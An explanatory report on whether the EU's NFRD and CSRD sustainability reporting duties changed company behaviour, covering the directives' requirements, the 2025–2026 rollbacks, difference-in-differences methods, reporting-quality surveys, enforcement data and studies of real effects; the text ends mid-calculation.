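# Does mandatory non-financial disclosure change firm behaviour? Evidence from EU reporting directives and its bearing on energy reporting for frontier AI training

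## What the EU reporting directives require and how their effects are measured

Non-financial disclosure is a company's publication of information that is not in its financial accounts, such as its energy use, emissions, treatment of workers and measures to prevent bribery. Many companies publish this information voluntarily, but the largest companies in the European Union have had to do so since financial year 2017, first under the Non-Financial Reporting Directive (NFRD) of 2014 and then, from financial year 2024, under the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive (CSRD) of 2022. A directive binds the EU's member states, which must each write its rules into national law, so companies' reporting duties come from national statutes.

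Both directives require companies to report on matters such as energy use and the treatment of staff, but do not require them to use less energy or treat staff better. Researchers have had most of a decade of reports to study whether publishing this information changes what companies do. Legislators also use disclosure requirements in newer fields, most recently for the energy and computing power that developers of the largest AI models use in training.

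### From a report to a change in conduct

The European Union's *Directive 2014/95/EU* (2014), the legal text of the first directive (the NFRD), states the modest aim of making company information more relevant, consistent and comparable. The European Parliament's *Corporate governance* (2014), a summary of the final act, adds the larger aim of making business behaviour more transparent and responsible.

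The EU explained how the two aims connect in the recitals, the numbered reasons that precede the articles of an EU law. It argued that disclosure helps with measuring, monitoring and managing a company's performance and its impact on society, and that investors' access to the information is a step towards rewarding investment in efficiency. It was more open about the mechanism when discussing company boards, writing that publishing a diversity policy would "put indirect pressure on undertakings to have more diversified boards". However, a company without such a policy only has to say so and explain why.

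The argument is that a company measures something and reports the figure, someone who can act on the figure reads it, and the company responds by changing what it does. For example, a food producer with forty plants may never have added up its electricity use. To report a total, it has to collect the bills or install meters. Once the total is public, a pension fund that owns shares can compare it with a competitor's and ask why the producer's is a third higher. The producer may then replace its old refrigeration units.

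Disclosure can fail to change behaviour at any step. The producer may publish a rough estimate because it never installed the meters, or publish an accurate figure in a format that can't be compared with other companies' figures. The pension fund may read the figure and decide that electricity is too small a cost to matter. Or the producer may respond by improving how its report is written without changing its operations. Researchers use the term "real effect" for a change in what a company does, as opposed to what it writes, and much of their work is separating the two.

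The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2464* (2022), known as the CSRD, acknowledges in its recitals that few citizens or consumers consult annual reports directly. It relies on two other groups of readers. Investors and asset managers want to know how sustainability issues could affect their investments and how those investments affect people and the environment. Non-governmental organisations, trade unions and employers' bodies want to hold companies to account. Many investors get the information indirectly, by buying data from commercial providers that collect it from company reports and other sources.

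Reporting can change a company's behaviour even if no outsider reads the report. A manager who sees the electricity total for the first time may cut waste to save money. According to the CSRD's recitals, reporting can also help companies identify and manage their own risks. A company may also act before it publishes anything, so that its first public figure looks respectable, which would make the effect of reporting harder to measure.

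### What the NFRD asked for

The NFRD applied to "public-interest entities" that were large and had more than 500 employees on average over the year. Public-interest entities are companies with securities listed on an EU regulated market, banks, insurers and any others that a member state designates. A parent company counted employees across its whole group. A subsidiary did not have to report if its parent's report included it, so much of the information exists only at group level. Member states could extend the duty to more companies.

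Each covered company had to publish a non-financial statement on, at a minimum, the environment, social and employee matters, respect for human rights, and corruption and bribery. The statement had to describe the business model, the company's policies on these subjects and their outcomes, the principal risks and how the company managed them, and the performance indicators relevant to its business. The NFRD's articles prescribe no energy or emissions figure. Only a recital mentions energy use, greenhouse gas emissions and water use, and it asks for details of them "as appropriate", so a company could plausibly comply without reporting how much energy it used.

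The rule on policies was "comply or explain". A company with no policy on one of the subjects had to give a clear and reasoned explanation for not having one. A company that did nothing about water pollution, for example, could comply with the law by saying so and giving its reasons. Lawmakers may have hoped that boards would be embarrassed to sign such an explanation.

Companies could choose their reporting format. They could follow a national, European or international framework, such as the Global Reporting Initiative or the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises, or none at all, but had to name any framework they used. Member states could let them publish a separate report on a website up to six months after the balance sheet date. The auditor had to check only that the statement existed, though member states could require independent verification of its contents. The directive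 required member states to have effective enforcement procedures but set no penalty of its own.

Most studies of real effects in the EU concern the NFRD, a loose rule, because it has been in force longest. Any small effect they find is therefore the effect of a loose rule. A stricter rule could change firm behaviour more, or it could merely cost more.

### What the CSRD added

By 2021 the Commission had reviewed the NFRD and found it inadequate. According to the CSRD's recitals, many companies were leaving out important information, including complete figures for greenhouse gas emissions, and readers could neither compare nor fully trust what companies did publish. The Commission had issued voluntary guidelines in 2017, but the available evidence indicated that they had no significant effect on the quality of reporting. The explain rule was also a problem, according to the recitals, because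 it confused companies by treating policies differently from everything else in the statement. The CSRD dropped that rule. It also dropped the word "non-financial", on the ground that such information increasingly has financial relevance.

The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) replaced the free choice of framework with a detailed list of what a report must contain. The Commission adopted the first set in July 2023. Each item on the list is a "datapoint", a number or piece of text that a reader can look for in the same place in every report. The CSRD also widened the range of subjects, so companies now have to disclose any sustainability targets they have set and their progress towards them, the role of the board, and any plans to make their business compatible with limiting global warming to 1.5 °C. The directive still does not oblige them to have targets or plans.

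A company reports only the datapoints that are material. The directive's principle of double materiality covers both the company's impacts on people and the environment and the effects of sustainability matters on the company's own development, performance and position. Information that is material from either perspective belongs in the report. For example, a brewery that draws on a shrinking aquifer may dry out its neighbours' wells, which is an impact, and may have to stop production in a drought, which is a financial risk. Even if the brewery's own well is deep enough to be safe from any drought, it must still report its effect on its neighbours' wells. The two perspectives were already implicit in the NFRD, but the Commission's review found that companies often failed to understand or apply them.

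Each company assesses materiality itself and has some discretion in doing so. Two similar companies can therefore reach different judgements about whether a subject is material, and then one publishes a figure that the other does not.

The other large addition was assurance, an outside check of the report. For limited assurance, the auditor does a restricted set of checks and concludes that nothing they found suggests the report is materially wrong. Reasonable assurance, the level of an ordinary audit of accounts, requires enough testing for the auditor to state that the report is right in all material respects. The CSRD started with limited assurance and left open a later move to reasonable assurance.

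The CSRD was also meant to reach many more companies. It covered all large companies, listed or not, and listed small and medium-sized ones. *Omnibus I package* (2026), by the Belgian law firm Eubelius, explains that a company counted as large if it met two of three criteria: a balance sheet of 25 million euros, turnover of 50 million euros and 250 employees. Lawmakers justified including unlisted companies mainly by their impacts and their accountability, since a family-owned chemical works can pollute a river as much as a listed one can.

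### The delay of 2025 and Omnibus I

Most of those companies have never had to report. The CSRD was to apply in waves, starting with the companies already under the NFRD, and only this first wave had begun when the EU changed course, citing competitiveness. In February 2025 the Commission set out a programme for simplifying EU rules, and in April the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/794* (2025), widely known as the "stop-the-clock" directive, delayed the second and third waves by two years, but not the first. The Dutch law firm De Brauw (2025) noted that this left companies with 501 to 1,000 employees in an awkward position, because they had to keep reporting under a rule that the Commission was already proposing to lift for them. The Dutch government pushed unsuccessfully to delay the first wave too. The Netherlands had not yet written the CSRD into its own law, although the first wave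 should have become subject to it there from financial year 2024.

*Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026), known as Omnibus I, made the larger change on 24 February 2026. It limits the reporting duty to companies and groups that have both more than 1,000 employees on average and a turnover of more than 450 million euros. The old test required a company to meet only two of three criteria. A company with 900 employees now has no duty to report, even if its turnover is several billion euros a year. Companies outside the scope may still report voluntarily.

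A separate rule covers companies from outside the EU. An EU subsidiary or branch must publish a sustainability report on its foreign parent if the parent's group had a turnover above 450 million euros in the EU in each of the last two years and the subsidiary or branch itself has a turnover above 200 million. The earlier thresholds were 150 million for the group and 40 million for a branch. There is no employee threshold. The duty starts with financial years from 1 January 2028, according to *EU Omnibus I Finalized*, a guide by the compliance software vendor Compliance & Risks, so the first reports are due in 2029. Eye on ESG's *EU Delays CSRD and CSDDD Implementation with Stop-the-Clock Directive* (2025) noted that the 2025 delay did not change this date.

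The table gives the first financial year on which each group of companies has to report. The report itself appears in the following year.

| Companies | As planned in 2022 | After the April 2025 delay | After Omnibus I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public-interest entities with over 500 employees (first wave) | 2024 | 2024 | 2024, but those not above both new thresholds leave after 2026 |
| Other large companies (second wave) | 2025 | 2027 | 2027, if above both new thresholds |
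| Listed small and medium-sized companies (third wave) | 2026 | 2028 | No duty |
| Parents outside the EU | 2028 | 2028 | 2028, with higher thresholds |

Member states may exempt the departing first-wave companies sooner, for financial years 2025 and 2026. Omnibus I entered into force on 18 March 2026, and the European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* gives 19 March 2027 as the deadline for writing it into national law. Two otherwise similar companies with 700 employees each may therefore temporarily have different duties if only one has its seat in a country that used the exemption. This difference could help researchers study the withdrawal of a reporting duty, which they can rarely observe.

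Omnibus I also changed the content of the duty. It removed the planned standards for particular industries and any requirement to adopt standards for reasonable assurance, so companies must still obtain limited assurance but will not have to move to the stricter level. Companies with up to 1,000 employees may refuse a reporting company's requests for information beyond what a voluntary standard contains. Reporting companies also have clearer rights to withhold information. They may omit trade secrets if they disclose that they have used the exemption and reconsider it every year. They may omit other commercially harmful information only in exceptional cases, when they have found no harmless way to present it, such as in aggregate, and when the omission does not prevent a fair understanding of the company's impacts. The trade-secret exemption does not have this fairness condition, and it might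 cover an energy figure that would reveal to competitors how a production process works.

The assurance rules are unfinished. Omnibus I moved the Commission's deadline for adopting limited assurance standards from October 2026 to 1 July 2027. *European Commission opens consultation on sustainability reporting assurance standards* (Sustainability Online, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 the Commission asked companies, auditors and investors for their views on a draft. Auditors have therefore checked the first CSRD reports without a common EU standard, which, according to the recitals of Omnibus I, has contributed to the problems companies complained of.

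### The simplified standards

The ESRS themselves have shrunk. EFRAG, the association that advises the Commission on reporting standards, submitted a shorter draft in December 2025, and the Commission adopted a modified version on 3 July 2026. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/2772* (2026) reports that EFRAG's draft cut the mandatory datapoints by 61%. *The European Commission has adopted revised sustainability reporting standards* (2026), from the Polish audit oversight agency PANA, reports that the final version cuts more than 60% of mandatory datapoints and more than 70% of all datapoints.

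EFRAG estimated that its draft would save companies in scope an average of 34% of their reporting costs over five years. Including the effects on suppliers, the total savings came to about 4.7 billion euros for 2027 to 2031. EFRAG also judged that users of the reports would lose little, but it assessed this loss mainly in words because the value of information to readers is hard to put into euros. Nobody has yet tested what readers can no longer find out.

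The new standards have mixed implications for whether reporting changes company behaviour. They emphasise numbers over narrative, which should make reports easier to compare. Under the standards, companies "shall not" report information that is not material, with some exceptions, whereas EFRAG had written only that they need not. This should reduce padding. However, the European Commission lets companies choose whether to count greenhouse gas emissions from the operations they control financially or from those they control operationally. The two methods can give very different totals for a company that operates plants on behalf of other owners, so a reader comparing two companies, or two years of one company, has to check which method was used for each figure.

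Neither the Parliament nor the Council objected to the revised standards within the two months allowed, according to the law firm Linklaters' *EU Commission adopts revised ESRS and voluntary reporting standard* (2026). The standards appeared in the EU's Official Journal in September and, according to *Revised ESRS become law*, a notice from the digital reporting consortium XBRL, entered into force on 10 November 2026. Companies must use them for financial years from 1 January 2027. For 2026 they may apply the old standards, the new ones, or the old ones with certain of the new reliefs, and must state which they chose. This choice will make reports on 2026 hard to compare. Machine-readable tagging, which would let an investor's software extract the same datapoint from every report, is not yet compulsory. EFRAG planned to deliver the final list of tags for the new standards by the end of 2026.

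### Difference-in-differences

To measure the directive's effect on emissions, a researcher has to estimate how much covered companies would have emitted in the same years without it, which nobody can observe. A fall in these companies' emissions after 2017 would show very little on its own, because electricity was getting cleaner across Europe and energy prices, technology and public opinion were changing too.

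Difference-in-differences is the usual way round the problem. The researcher finds similar companies that the rule does not cover and takes the change in their figures as a stand-in for what would have happened to the covered ones anyway:

effect = (covered after − covered before) − (uncovered after − uncovered before)

Say that average emissions of covered firms fall from 100 to 90 and those of uncovered firms from 100 to 95. Then

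effect = (90 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −10 − (−5) = −5

Half of the fall of 10 would have happened regardless, and the rule accounts for the other 5. In a study with many firms and years, researchers usually estimate the same quantity with a regression:

Y(i,t) = a(i) + b(t) + δ · D(i,t) + e(i,t)

Y(i,t) is the emissions of firm i in year t. The term a(i) captures permanent differences between firms, such as whether a firm makes steel, and b(t) captures whatever affects all firms in a given year, such as a jump in gas prices. D(i,t) equals 1 if the rule covers the firm in that year and 0 otherwise, and e(i,t) is what remains unexplained. The coefficient δ is the estimated effect of the rule. With two groups and two periods, it equals the −5 in the example.

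The method relies on the parallel-trends assumption, which is that without the rule, the average for covered firms would have changed by as much as the average for uncovered firms did. The two groups can still differ at the start. If covered firms would have cut emissions by 8 anyway, perhaps because they are bigger and their shareholders had already begun to complain, then the rule's true effect is only −2, and the estimate of −5 is more than twice as large.

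The assumption of parallel trends is hard to satisfy for the NFRD because the directive applied to large, mostly listed companies. Smaller European companies can serve as a comparison group, but they get less attention from investors and journalists. Large companies outside the EU are closer in size but face different energy prices and laws. Comparing firms just above and just below 500 employees makes the groups more alike but excludes the largest companies, which produce most of the emissions. Researchers can also check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the rule. Similar earlier trends make the assumption more plausible, but they cannot prove that the trends would have stayed parallel without the rule.

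The choice of units matters when the groups differ in size. If covered firms go from 1,000 to 900 tonnes and uncovered firms from 100 to 95, the estimated effect is −95 tonnes. In percentages, covered firms' emissions fall by 10% and uncovered firms' by 5%, so the estimated effect is −5 percentage points. Measuring in tonnes assumes that, without the rule, covered firms would have cut the same number of tonnes as uncovered firms, while measuring in percentages assumes they would have cut the same share. The second assumption usually makes more sense for emissions.

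The comparison group must also be unaffected by the rule. A covered carmaker that has to report on its suppliers will send them questionnaires, and a supplier that starts metering its energy to answer them may well use less of it. If this accounts for 2 of the 5 points by which uncovered firms improved, the directive's effect on covered firms was −7, and the method understates it. The opposite problem arises in countries that had reporting laws before the NFRD, where covered firms were already reporting and had less left to change.

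### Companies that see a rule coming

Early action by companies is harder to account for, because the EU legislates slowly and in public. The European Parliament called for a proposal on non-financial disclosure in February 2013, the directive followed in October 2014, and companies had to report from financial year 2017. Companies that followed the process had about four years' notice, and research on the NFRD has found that some started to change before they had to report.

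Suppose both groups stand at 100 in 2013. By 2016 the covered firms have cut their emissions to 96 because they know they will soon have to publish them, while uncovered firms remain at 100. After the rule takes effect the averages are 90 and 95. A researcher who uses 2016 as the "before" year calculates

(90 − 96) − (95 − 100) = −6 − (−5) = −1

and concludes that the directive did next to nothing. With 2013 as the starting point the answer is

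(90 − 100) − (95 − 100) = −5

The missing 4 points are the cut that companies made before the starting year. That cut lowered the baseline, so the measured effect leaves it out.

The bias can also overstate the directive's effect. A company might postpone an improvement from 2016 to 2017 so that it appears in the first compulsory report. If this kept covered firms at 102 in 2016, the calculation would give (90 − 102) − (95 − 100) = −7, which includes 2 points of improvement that the directive only delayed.

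The standard remedy is to start the comparison before anyone expected the rule, but a longer window includes more unrelated events. The Paris climate agreement of 2015, for example, falls between 2013 and 2017. If the agreement changed large companies' behaviour more than small ones', the longer comparison will count some of that difference as an effect of the NFRD. Checking earlier trends is of limited help, because a gap that opens in 2015 could mean that covered firms were anticipating the rule or that they would have diverged anyway. To distinguish the two, researchers can check whether the gap opens soon after the 2014 vote and whether it is wider among firms that had never reported before.

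The CSRD will be even harder to study in this way. The EU postponed reporting for the second wave of companies in mid-April 2025. For those that follow the calendar year, this was more than three months into the first financial year they expected to report on, and many must have been collecting data by then. Omnibus I has since permanently exempted a large share of the second wave. These companies may be unsuitable as an uncovered comparison group, because they may already have bought meters and read the results while preparing to report.

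## How fully companies reported under the two directives

Almost every company covered by the NFRD published a report, but few reports contained much that an outsider could use. The Alliance for Corporate Transparency, a group of civil society organisations, surveyed 1,000 large companies across the EU for its *2019 Research Report* (2019). About 19 out of 20 had published non-financial information, but when the researchers graded the content of each report, scores fell quickly as they looked for more detail.

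### What companies published under the NFRD

On climate change, 82% of the companies described a policy, but only 35% stated specific issues and objectives, and 28% reported results against a target. A company could say it was committed to reducing its footprint without giving a baseline, an amount or a deadline. The gap was wider for human rights, where over 80% described a policy and 6% reported results against targets.

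Companies published emissions figures more often. In the most polluting industries, 77% reported their direct emissions (Scope 1), such as exhaust from their own boilers and trucks, and 61% reported emissions from producing the energy they bought (Scope 2). Across all industries, 35% reported emissions from elsewhere in their value chain (Scope 3), such as those of their suppliers. Only 30% related their Scope 1 emissions to output or sales, and 13% did so for Scope 2. Without such a ratio, a reader can't easily tell whether a factory became cleaner or just produced less.

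The figures were also hard to find. Only 22% of companies gathered their indicators in a summary, while 68% scattered them through the text and about 10% gave none, so an analyst comparing companies would have had to search most of the reports page by page. Some totals were of little use even once found. Nearly half of the companies disclosed their total water use, but only 5% said how much they consumed in places where water is scarce.

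Some of these low scores reflect strict grading more than any breach of the law. The Alliance for Corporate Transparency, which wanted legislators to tighten the directive, used criteria from leading international standards that in places ask for more than the NFRD did. Its comparison over time is stronger evidence. It read the reports of the same 105 energy, health care and technology companies in 2018 and 2019, and fewer of them gave specific climate issues and targets the second time. The number that disclosed nothing about the general structure and risks of their supply chains rose from 51 to 70. Practice alone evidently did not improve the reports, at least in the first two years. The Alliance's *Analysis of 250 companies' climate and human rights disclosures finds gap* (2021) shows that specific data on risks, targets and indicators were still missing two years later.

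Companies did disclose more over a longer period. Kerstin Forster and colleagues used a large language model to search about 9,000 reports by Europe's 600 largest listed companies for 501 environmental, social and governance (ESG) indicators. According to LMU Munich's *Sustainability reports* (2026), the average number of indicators that companies disclosed rose by 52.4% between 2014 and 2023. Companies with low ESG scores from commercial raters disclosed 39.4% fewer indicators than the top tenth of performers in 2014, but only 6.8% fewer in 2023.

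This increase includes whatever companies would have disclosed anyway under pressure from investors or in preparation for the CSRD, so it isn't an estimate of the NFRD's effect. The increase also makes trends in the published figures hard to interpret. Reported Scope 3 emissions grew more than fivefold over the decade, mainly because companies counted more categories of emissions. A company that adds business travel and purchased steel to its total will appear to pollute more even if its actual emissions haven't changed.

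### Companies that reported only when they had to

A count of indicators also doesn't show whether the text around them is informative. A 2024 study by researchers including Ries Breijer and Michael Erkens, described in Nyenrode Business University's *Mandating company reporting won't enhance transparency*, separated companies that chose to report from those that reported only once the law required it.

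The study covered the 497 companies in the STOXX Europe 600 share index that were subject to the NFRD, and used their reports for financial years 2012 to 2020. A company counted as a reporter only if it published a separate or integrated report that followed an internationally recognised framework. By this test, 150 companies reported throughout, 54 started before the duty took effect, 51 started only afterwards, 69 reported on and off, and 173 never did. Under a looser test, which also accepted annual reports that merely referred to a framework, only 29 companies never reported, so many had evidently met the directive with a few pages in their annual report.

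The main comparison was between early and late starters. After the researchers dropped companies with missing data, it came down to 40 early and 37 late ones. To measure how much boilerplate the reports contained, they used three readability formulas. One of these, the Gunning Fog index, is

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with three or more syllables)

The researchers used three formulas to compare the readability of each company's last annual report before it began non-financial reporting with that of everything it published in its first year of doing so. One formula gives a text with 25 words per sentence and 20% long words a score of 0.4 × (25 + 20) = 18, and a higher score means a harder text. Early starters' texts became no harder to read, but late starters' texts became harder by all three formulas.

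The researchers also looked at the bid-ask spread, the gap between the prices at which traders will buy and sell a share. It tends to widen when some traders know more about a company than others. After early starters began to report, their spread narrowed by 0.135 in the study's units. The change for late starters was 0.146 higher, so their spread widened by 0.011. The researchers interpret this as a sign that late starters' reports left investors worse informed. But 0.011 is close to zero, and a more cautious reading is that investors learned something from the early starters' reports and next to nothing from the late starters'.

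Breijer, Erkens and their colleagues concluded that the directive's flexibility and lack of enforcement made it ineffective for companies with little incentive to disclose anything meaningful. Their data support fairly well the claim that reluctant companies wrote less useful reports, though readability is a rough measure of usefulness, since a page of precise energy accounting can score as badly as a page of platitudes. There is weaker evidence that flexibility and lack of enforcement were the cause, because all the companies faced the same flexible directive, and the researchers adjusted for differences in the rule of law between countries instead of measuring what stricter enforcement would do. Companies also chose when to start reporting, so early and late starters probably differed in other ways.

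The study's findings are compatible with the count of indicators. A reluctant company can add thirty figures to its report and still use the surrounding text to obscure which ones matter. The indicator data also run three years longer, to 2023, when the companies had far more practice and knew a stricter law was coming.

### Enforcement, penalties and assurance

The Commission had reached a similar conclusion before it proposed the CSRD. In its consultation on the NFRD (European Commission, 2020), 71% of respondents thought the information was not comparable enough, 60% thought it was not reliable enough and 57% thought it was not relevant enough. People who answer such consultations tend to have a grievance or an interest, but the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021) attributes the same problems to the wording of the law.

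Officials argued that the directive was hard to enforce mainly because its requirements were too general. If a company left out its electricity use, a supervisor who objected would first have to show that electricity was relevant to that business, and the company could disagree. Some national supervisors could not check the non-financial statement at all, because the EU law that sets out their powers over company reports did not mention it. The European Commission contrasted this with financial accounts, for which companies follow common standards, auditors check the contents and supervisors have a clear mandate.

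Countries differed in how far they went beyond the directive. Only Italy, Spain and France required an outside check of the statement's contents. In an interview for the University of Auckland's *When climate reporting fails to create impact* (2024), the accounting researcher Charl de Villiers suggested that weak penalties and a lack of guidelines and audits may partly explain why the directive achieved little. He called for "meaningful sanctions for non-disclosure".

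That is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The law firm Frank Bold, which coordinated the Alliance's surveys, found that national authorities were not open about how they enforced the directive, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Research finds barriers to supervision*, so it is hard to compare strict countries with lenient ones. The Alliance's survey did find that companies with targets were more likely to have their reports audited. An auditor may push a company to be specific, or a company that already takes the subject seriously may both set targets and pay for an audit.

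Companies in every country prepared their first CSRD reports under the same standards, and those in Italy, Spain and France covered the widest range of subjects. These are the three countries that had required assurance under the NFRD, so a few years of outside checks may have taught companies there to report more broadly. But three countries are a very small sample, and France already had strict national reporting rules before the NFRD.

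The best figures on enforcement come from the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's financial markets regulator, which collects them from national enforcers in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein). Its *Report on 2025 Corporate reporting enforcement and regulatory activities* (2026) covers both directives, because companies in countries that had not yet adopted the CSRD still reported under the NFRD. Enforcers examined the contents of 367 companies' statements, 18% of those in scope. In 35 other cases, all under the NFRD, they checked only that a statement existed.

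| Examinations of content in 2025 | NFRD | CSRD |
|---|---|---|
| Companies examined | 104 | 263 |
| Formal actions | 49 (47%) | 60 (23%) |
| Of which: new statement or public correction | 1 | 5 |
| Of which: correction in a future statement | 48 | 55 |

The breakdown by subject suggests that the difference in the table reflects what enforcers concentrated on, rather than worse reports or tougher enforcement under the NFRD. Of the actions under the NFRD, 84% concerned the EU taxonomy, a separate regulation that defines which economic activities count as environmentally sustainable and requires companies to report how much of their business qualifies. ESMA suggests that enforcers concentrated on the taxonomy because its rules specify more exactly what a company must report, which supports the Commission's argument about vague rules.

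Enforcers were also deliberately gentle with the first CSRD reports. In June 2025 ESMA announced that enforcement would be proportionate and use dialogue extensively, and enforcers made 34 informal recommendations on CSRD statements in addition to the 60 formal actions. These rates don't represent companies in general, because enforcers choose which companies to examine partly by the risk of error.

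Enforcers took action in 41% of their examinations of financial statements in the same year, although the rules for those statements are decades old and auditors check the accounts thoroughly. A high rate of corrections therefore does not by itself show that a reporting system has failed. But enforcers demanded an immediate public correction in about 11% of their actions on financial statements, against 6% for sustainability statements. So a company can usually wait until its next report to correct a wrong energy or emissions figure, by which time investors have had the figure for a year.

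### The first two years of CSRD reports

EFRAG has surveyed both rounds of reports under the CSRD. Its *State of Play 2025* (2025) covers 656 statements for financial year 2024, and *State of Play 2026* (2026) covers 905 for 2025. In both years it used generative AI to read the statements and had people check samples of the results. EFRAG has an interest in the success of its standards, but many of its findings are unflattering.

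The first reports averaged 115 pages and ranged from about 25 to 440. The number of subjects a company reported on explained only about 4% of the variation in length, and the company's size about 3%. Country mattered more, with Spanish statements averaging 233 pages and Nordic ones running much shorter. In the second year the average fell to 95 pages, mostly because the sample included more Nordic companies. Among the 554 companies present in both years, the average fell from 108 pages to 103.

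Reports became easier to compare by topic. Nearly all companies used the standards' own list of topics, so a reader can quickly see which of them consider water or pollution material. However, EFRAG found that the format and content of individual datapoints varied widely. One company might put a figure in a labelled table, while another might mention it only in running text. Climate transition plans, which set out how a company will adapt its business to a low-carbon economy, were especially uneven. In the first year, 55% of companies claimed to have one, but they did not consistently disclose the details needed to compare plans.

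The share with a transition plan rose to 69% in the second year, and companies present in both years showed the same 14-point increase. Almost all companies (98%) now reported at least one climate target, a much higher share than the Alliance had found in 2019, although the two surveys used different samples and criteria. Targets were rarer on other subjects. The average company judged 6.4 of the ten topics material and had measurable targets for 3.3 of them. Frank Bold's *New report on CSRD implementation highlights how transparency obligations drive meaningful change* (2025) argues that the first reports already show the directive changing practice. Companies are putting more plans and targets in writing, but these figures don't measure whether they use less energy.

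In the second year, 84% of companies judged energy to be a material subject, and the share was 85% among companies surveyed in both years. The others, about one in six, could leave out their energy use. EFRAG did not count how many of the companies that should have reported a complete energy figure did so.

Reports on other environmental subjects still gave overly broad totals. Where companies judged pollution, water, biodiversity or the circular economy material, 77% of the reporting was for the whole company worldwide, and almost no company broke its water figures down by river basin. The standards made reports fuller, but someone living near a plant would still learn little about it from most of them.

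Most of the companies also did not consult some of the readers lawmakers had in mind when deciding which subjects were material. While 97% consulted their own staff and managers and about 60% consulted investors, only 33% consulted non-governmental organisations and about 10% consulted trade unions. Their reports may therefore leave out subjects that non-governmental organisations and unions would want to read about.

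National enforcers looked more closely at smaller, risk-based samples of the first reports. According to ESMA, most companies satisfactorily described how they had decided what was material, but many did so in generic terms. Few fully explained how their sustainability figures connected to their financial accounts. For example, readers should have been able to find a large reported investment in efficient equipment in the company's accounts, but often could not. Climate reporting accounted for 40% of the formal actions under the CSRD, the largest share. ESMA thinks this may be because climate reporting is more mature and enforcers expect more of it.

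The evidence on what assurance adds is limited because EFRAG included only externally assured statements. About three quarters of the CSRD statements that enforcers examined were mandatory, so an auditor should have given limited assurance on them. Yet enforcers found material errors or omissions in nearly a quarter of all the statements they examined. Limited assurance evidently lets some serious mistakes through, but it is unknown how many more there would be without it.

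The legal duty seems to keep some companies reporting. Of the 656 companies in the first survey, 102 were missing from the second. Some had probably published too late for EFRAG's April cut-off, but EFRAG notes that companies in countries without a national CSRD law had stopped publishing assured statements.

### The case for flexible rules

Legislators deliberately made the NFRD loose. Richard Howitt, who negotiated it for the European Parliament, wrote in his foreword to the Alliance's survey that they chose a "light touch" because most of Europe's large businesses were reporting on non-financial matters for the first time. A detailed standard in 2014 might have produced worse figures at a higher cost, or might not have passed at all.

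When the Commission proposed the stricter regime, the main objection was still the burden on companies. Baumüller (2021) judged many of the proposed requirements excessive and questioned how much administrative work was acceptable. cep's *Sustainability Reporting* rejected a reporting obligation in principle, although it accepted that external audits might make reports more reliable. The length of the first CSRD reports suggests that the concern about burden had some basis. Velte, however, complains in *A critical note on the EU Omnibus* that the debate treats reporting as bureaucracy and rarely discusses its potential benefits.

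But flexible rules are not always cheaper. The European Commission found that companies under the NFRD struggled to work out what to report, and then had to answer separate requests from investors and others who could not find what they needed. Some companies also seem to prefer a detailed standard. Almost 60% of listed companies in Luxembourg voluntarily used the new European standards for 2024, before the country had adopted the CSRD, according to Mondaq's *Corporate sustainability reporting in 2025* (2025). They may have valued the clarity, or they may have already paid to prepare and expected reporting under the standards to become mandatory soon.

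The other argument for flexibility is that the same topics are not relevant to every company. A bank and a cement works affect the world differently, and a rule that makes both report on every topic will produce information that nobody needs. The first CSRD reports support this. About 65% of non-financial companies considered the circular economy material, compared with only about 30% of financial ones, and just a tenth of all companies considered all ten topics material.

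Even Filip Gregor of Frank Bold, who advocates stricter rules, called for standardisation "balanced with flexibility", according to the pensions magazine IPE. The evidence from both directives favours giving companies more flexibility over which subjects they report on than over how they report them. Companies have good reasons to cover different subjects, but two companies that both report their energy use have much less reason to define it differently or put it in different places.

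## What companies changed under the two directives

Researchers disagree about whether the NFRD changed what companies do. Their estimates range from finding that companies' environmental ratings worsened relative to those of US companies to finding that greenhouse gas emissions fell by about a fifth. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what the researchers measured and which companies they used for comparison.

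### Companies that acted before they had to report

*Real Effects of a Widespread CSR Reporting Mandate* (Fiechter, Hitz and Lehmann, 2022) finds that large listed companies under the directive increased their corporate social responsibility (CSR) activities, meaning what they do about their social and environmental impacts, and that they started before the directive took effect. *Cross-Border Spillover Effects of Sustainability Reporting Mandate through Subsidiaries* (Kim, Korri and Myllymäki, 2025) describes the improvement as gradual, with stronger effects from 2016. Companies first had to report on the 2017 financial year, so readers of compulsory reports can't have caused the early improvement. Companies either expected the attention or learned something while preparing to report.

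The response came mostly from companies that had previously reported little and done little. This makes the directive a more plausible cause, because a general European enthusiasm for sustainability would probably have changed the behaviour of experienced reporters too. A company that had published detailed environmental reports for ten years had little new to reveal, whereas one that had published nothing would soon be compared with its competitors.

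Two limits matter for energy reporting. Fiechter and colleagues' data cover only one year after reporting became mandatory, so they can't show whether the improvement lasted. The improvement was mainly in social matters, such as the treatment of workers, rather than environmental ones.

Cuomo, Gaia and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of the EU non-financial reporting directive on corporate social responsibility*, studied companies outside finance in 17 EU countries from 2008 to 2018. The share of companies that published sustainability information rose from about 43% before the directive to about 66% in 2015–2018. After adjusting for company size, profitability and similar factors, the researchers estimated that environmental scores rose by 5.0 points and social scores by 4.4, using scores out of 100 from Refinitiv, a commercial rater.

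Those two figures compare the same region before and after, so they include the effects of everything else that happened in Europe. Cuomo and colleagues also paired EU companies with US companies of similar size and finances. Against this comparison group, the gains shrank by roughly half or more, to 2.0 points for the environment and 2.2 for social matters.

Their results also fit the idea that companies that started furthest behind responded most. In the before-and-after model, companies that began reporting only after the directive passed gained about 2.5 points more than others on the environment and 2.7 more on social matters. Companies with below-median assets gained 2.7 points more than larger ones on the environment and 2.0 more on social matters.

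That is slightly odd, because researchers at Nyenrode found that late starters wrote less readable reports. These companies may have changed their conduct more than their writing suggests, or the rater may have given them credit just for having a report.

### Studies with more years of data

de Villiers, Dumay and colleagues (2025), in *Does mandating corporate social and environmental disclosure improve social and environmental performance?*, followed 343 EU and 470 US companies from 2009 to 2020. They compared 2018–2020 with 2009–2013 and left out the years in between, when companies knew about the directive but had mostly not yet reported under it. If companies acted early and kept up the improvement, this design should detect it.

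The average Refinitiv scores for 2013 and 2020 show the main result without any statistical adjustment:

environmental: (68.4 − 58.4) − (48.6 − 32.0) = 10.0 − 16.6 = −6.6

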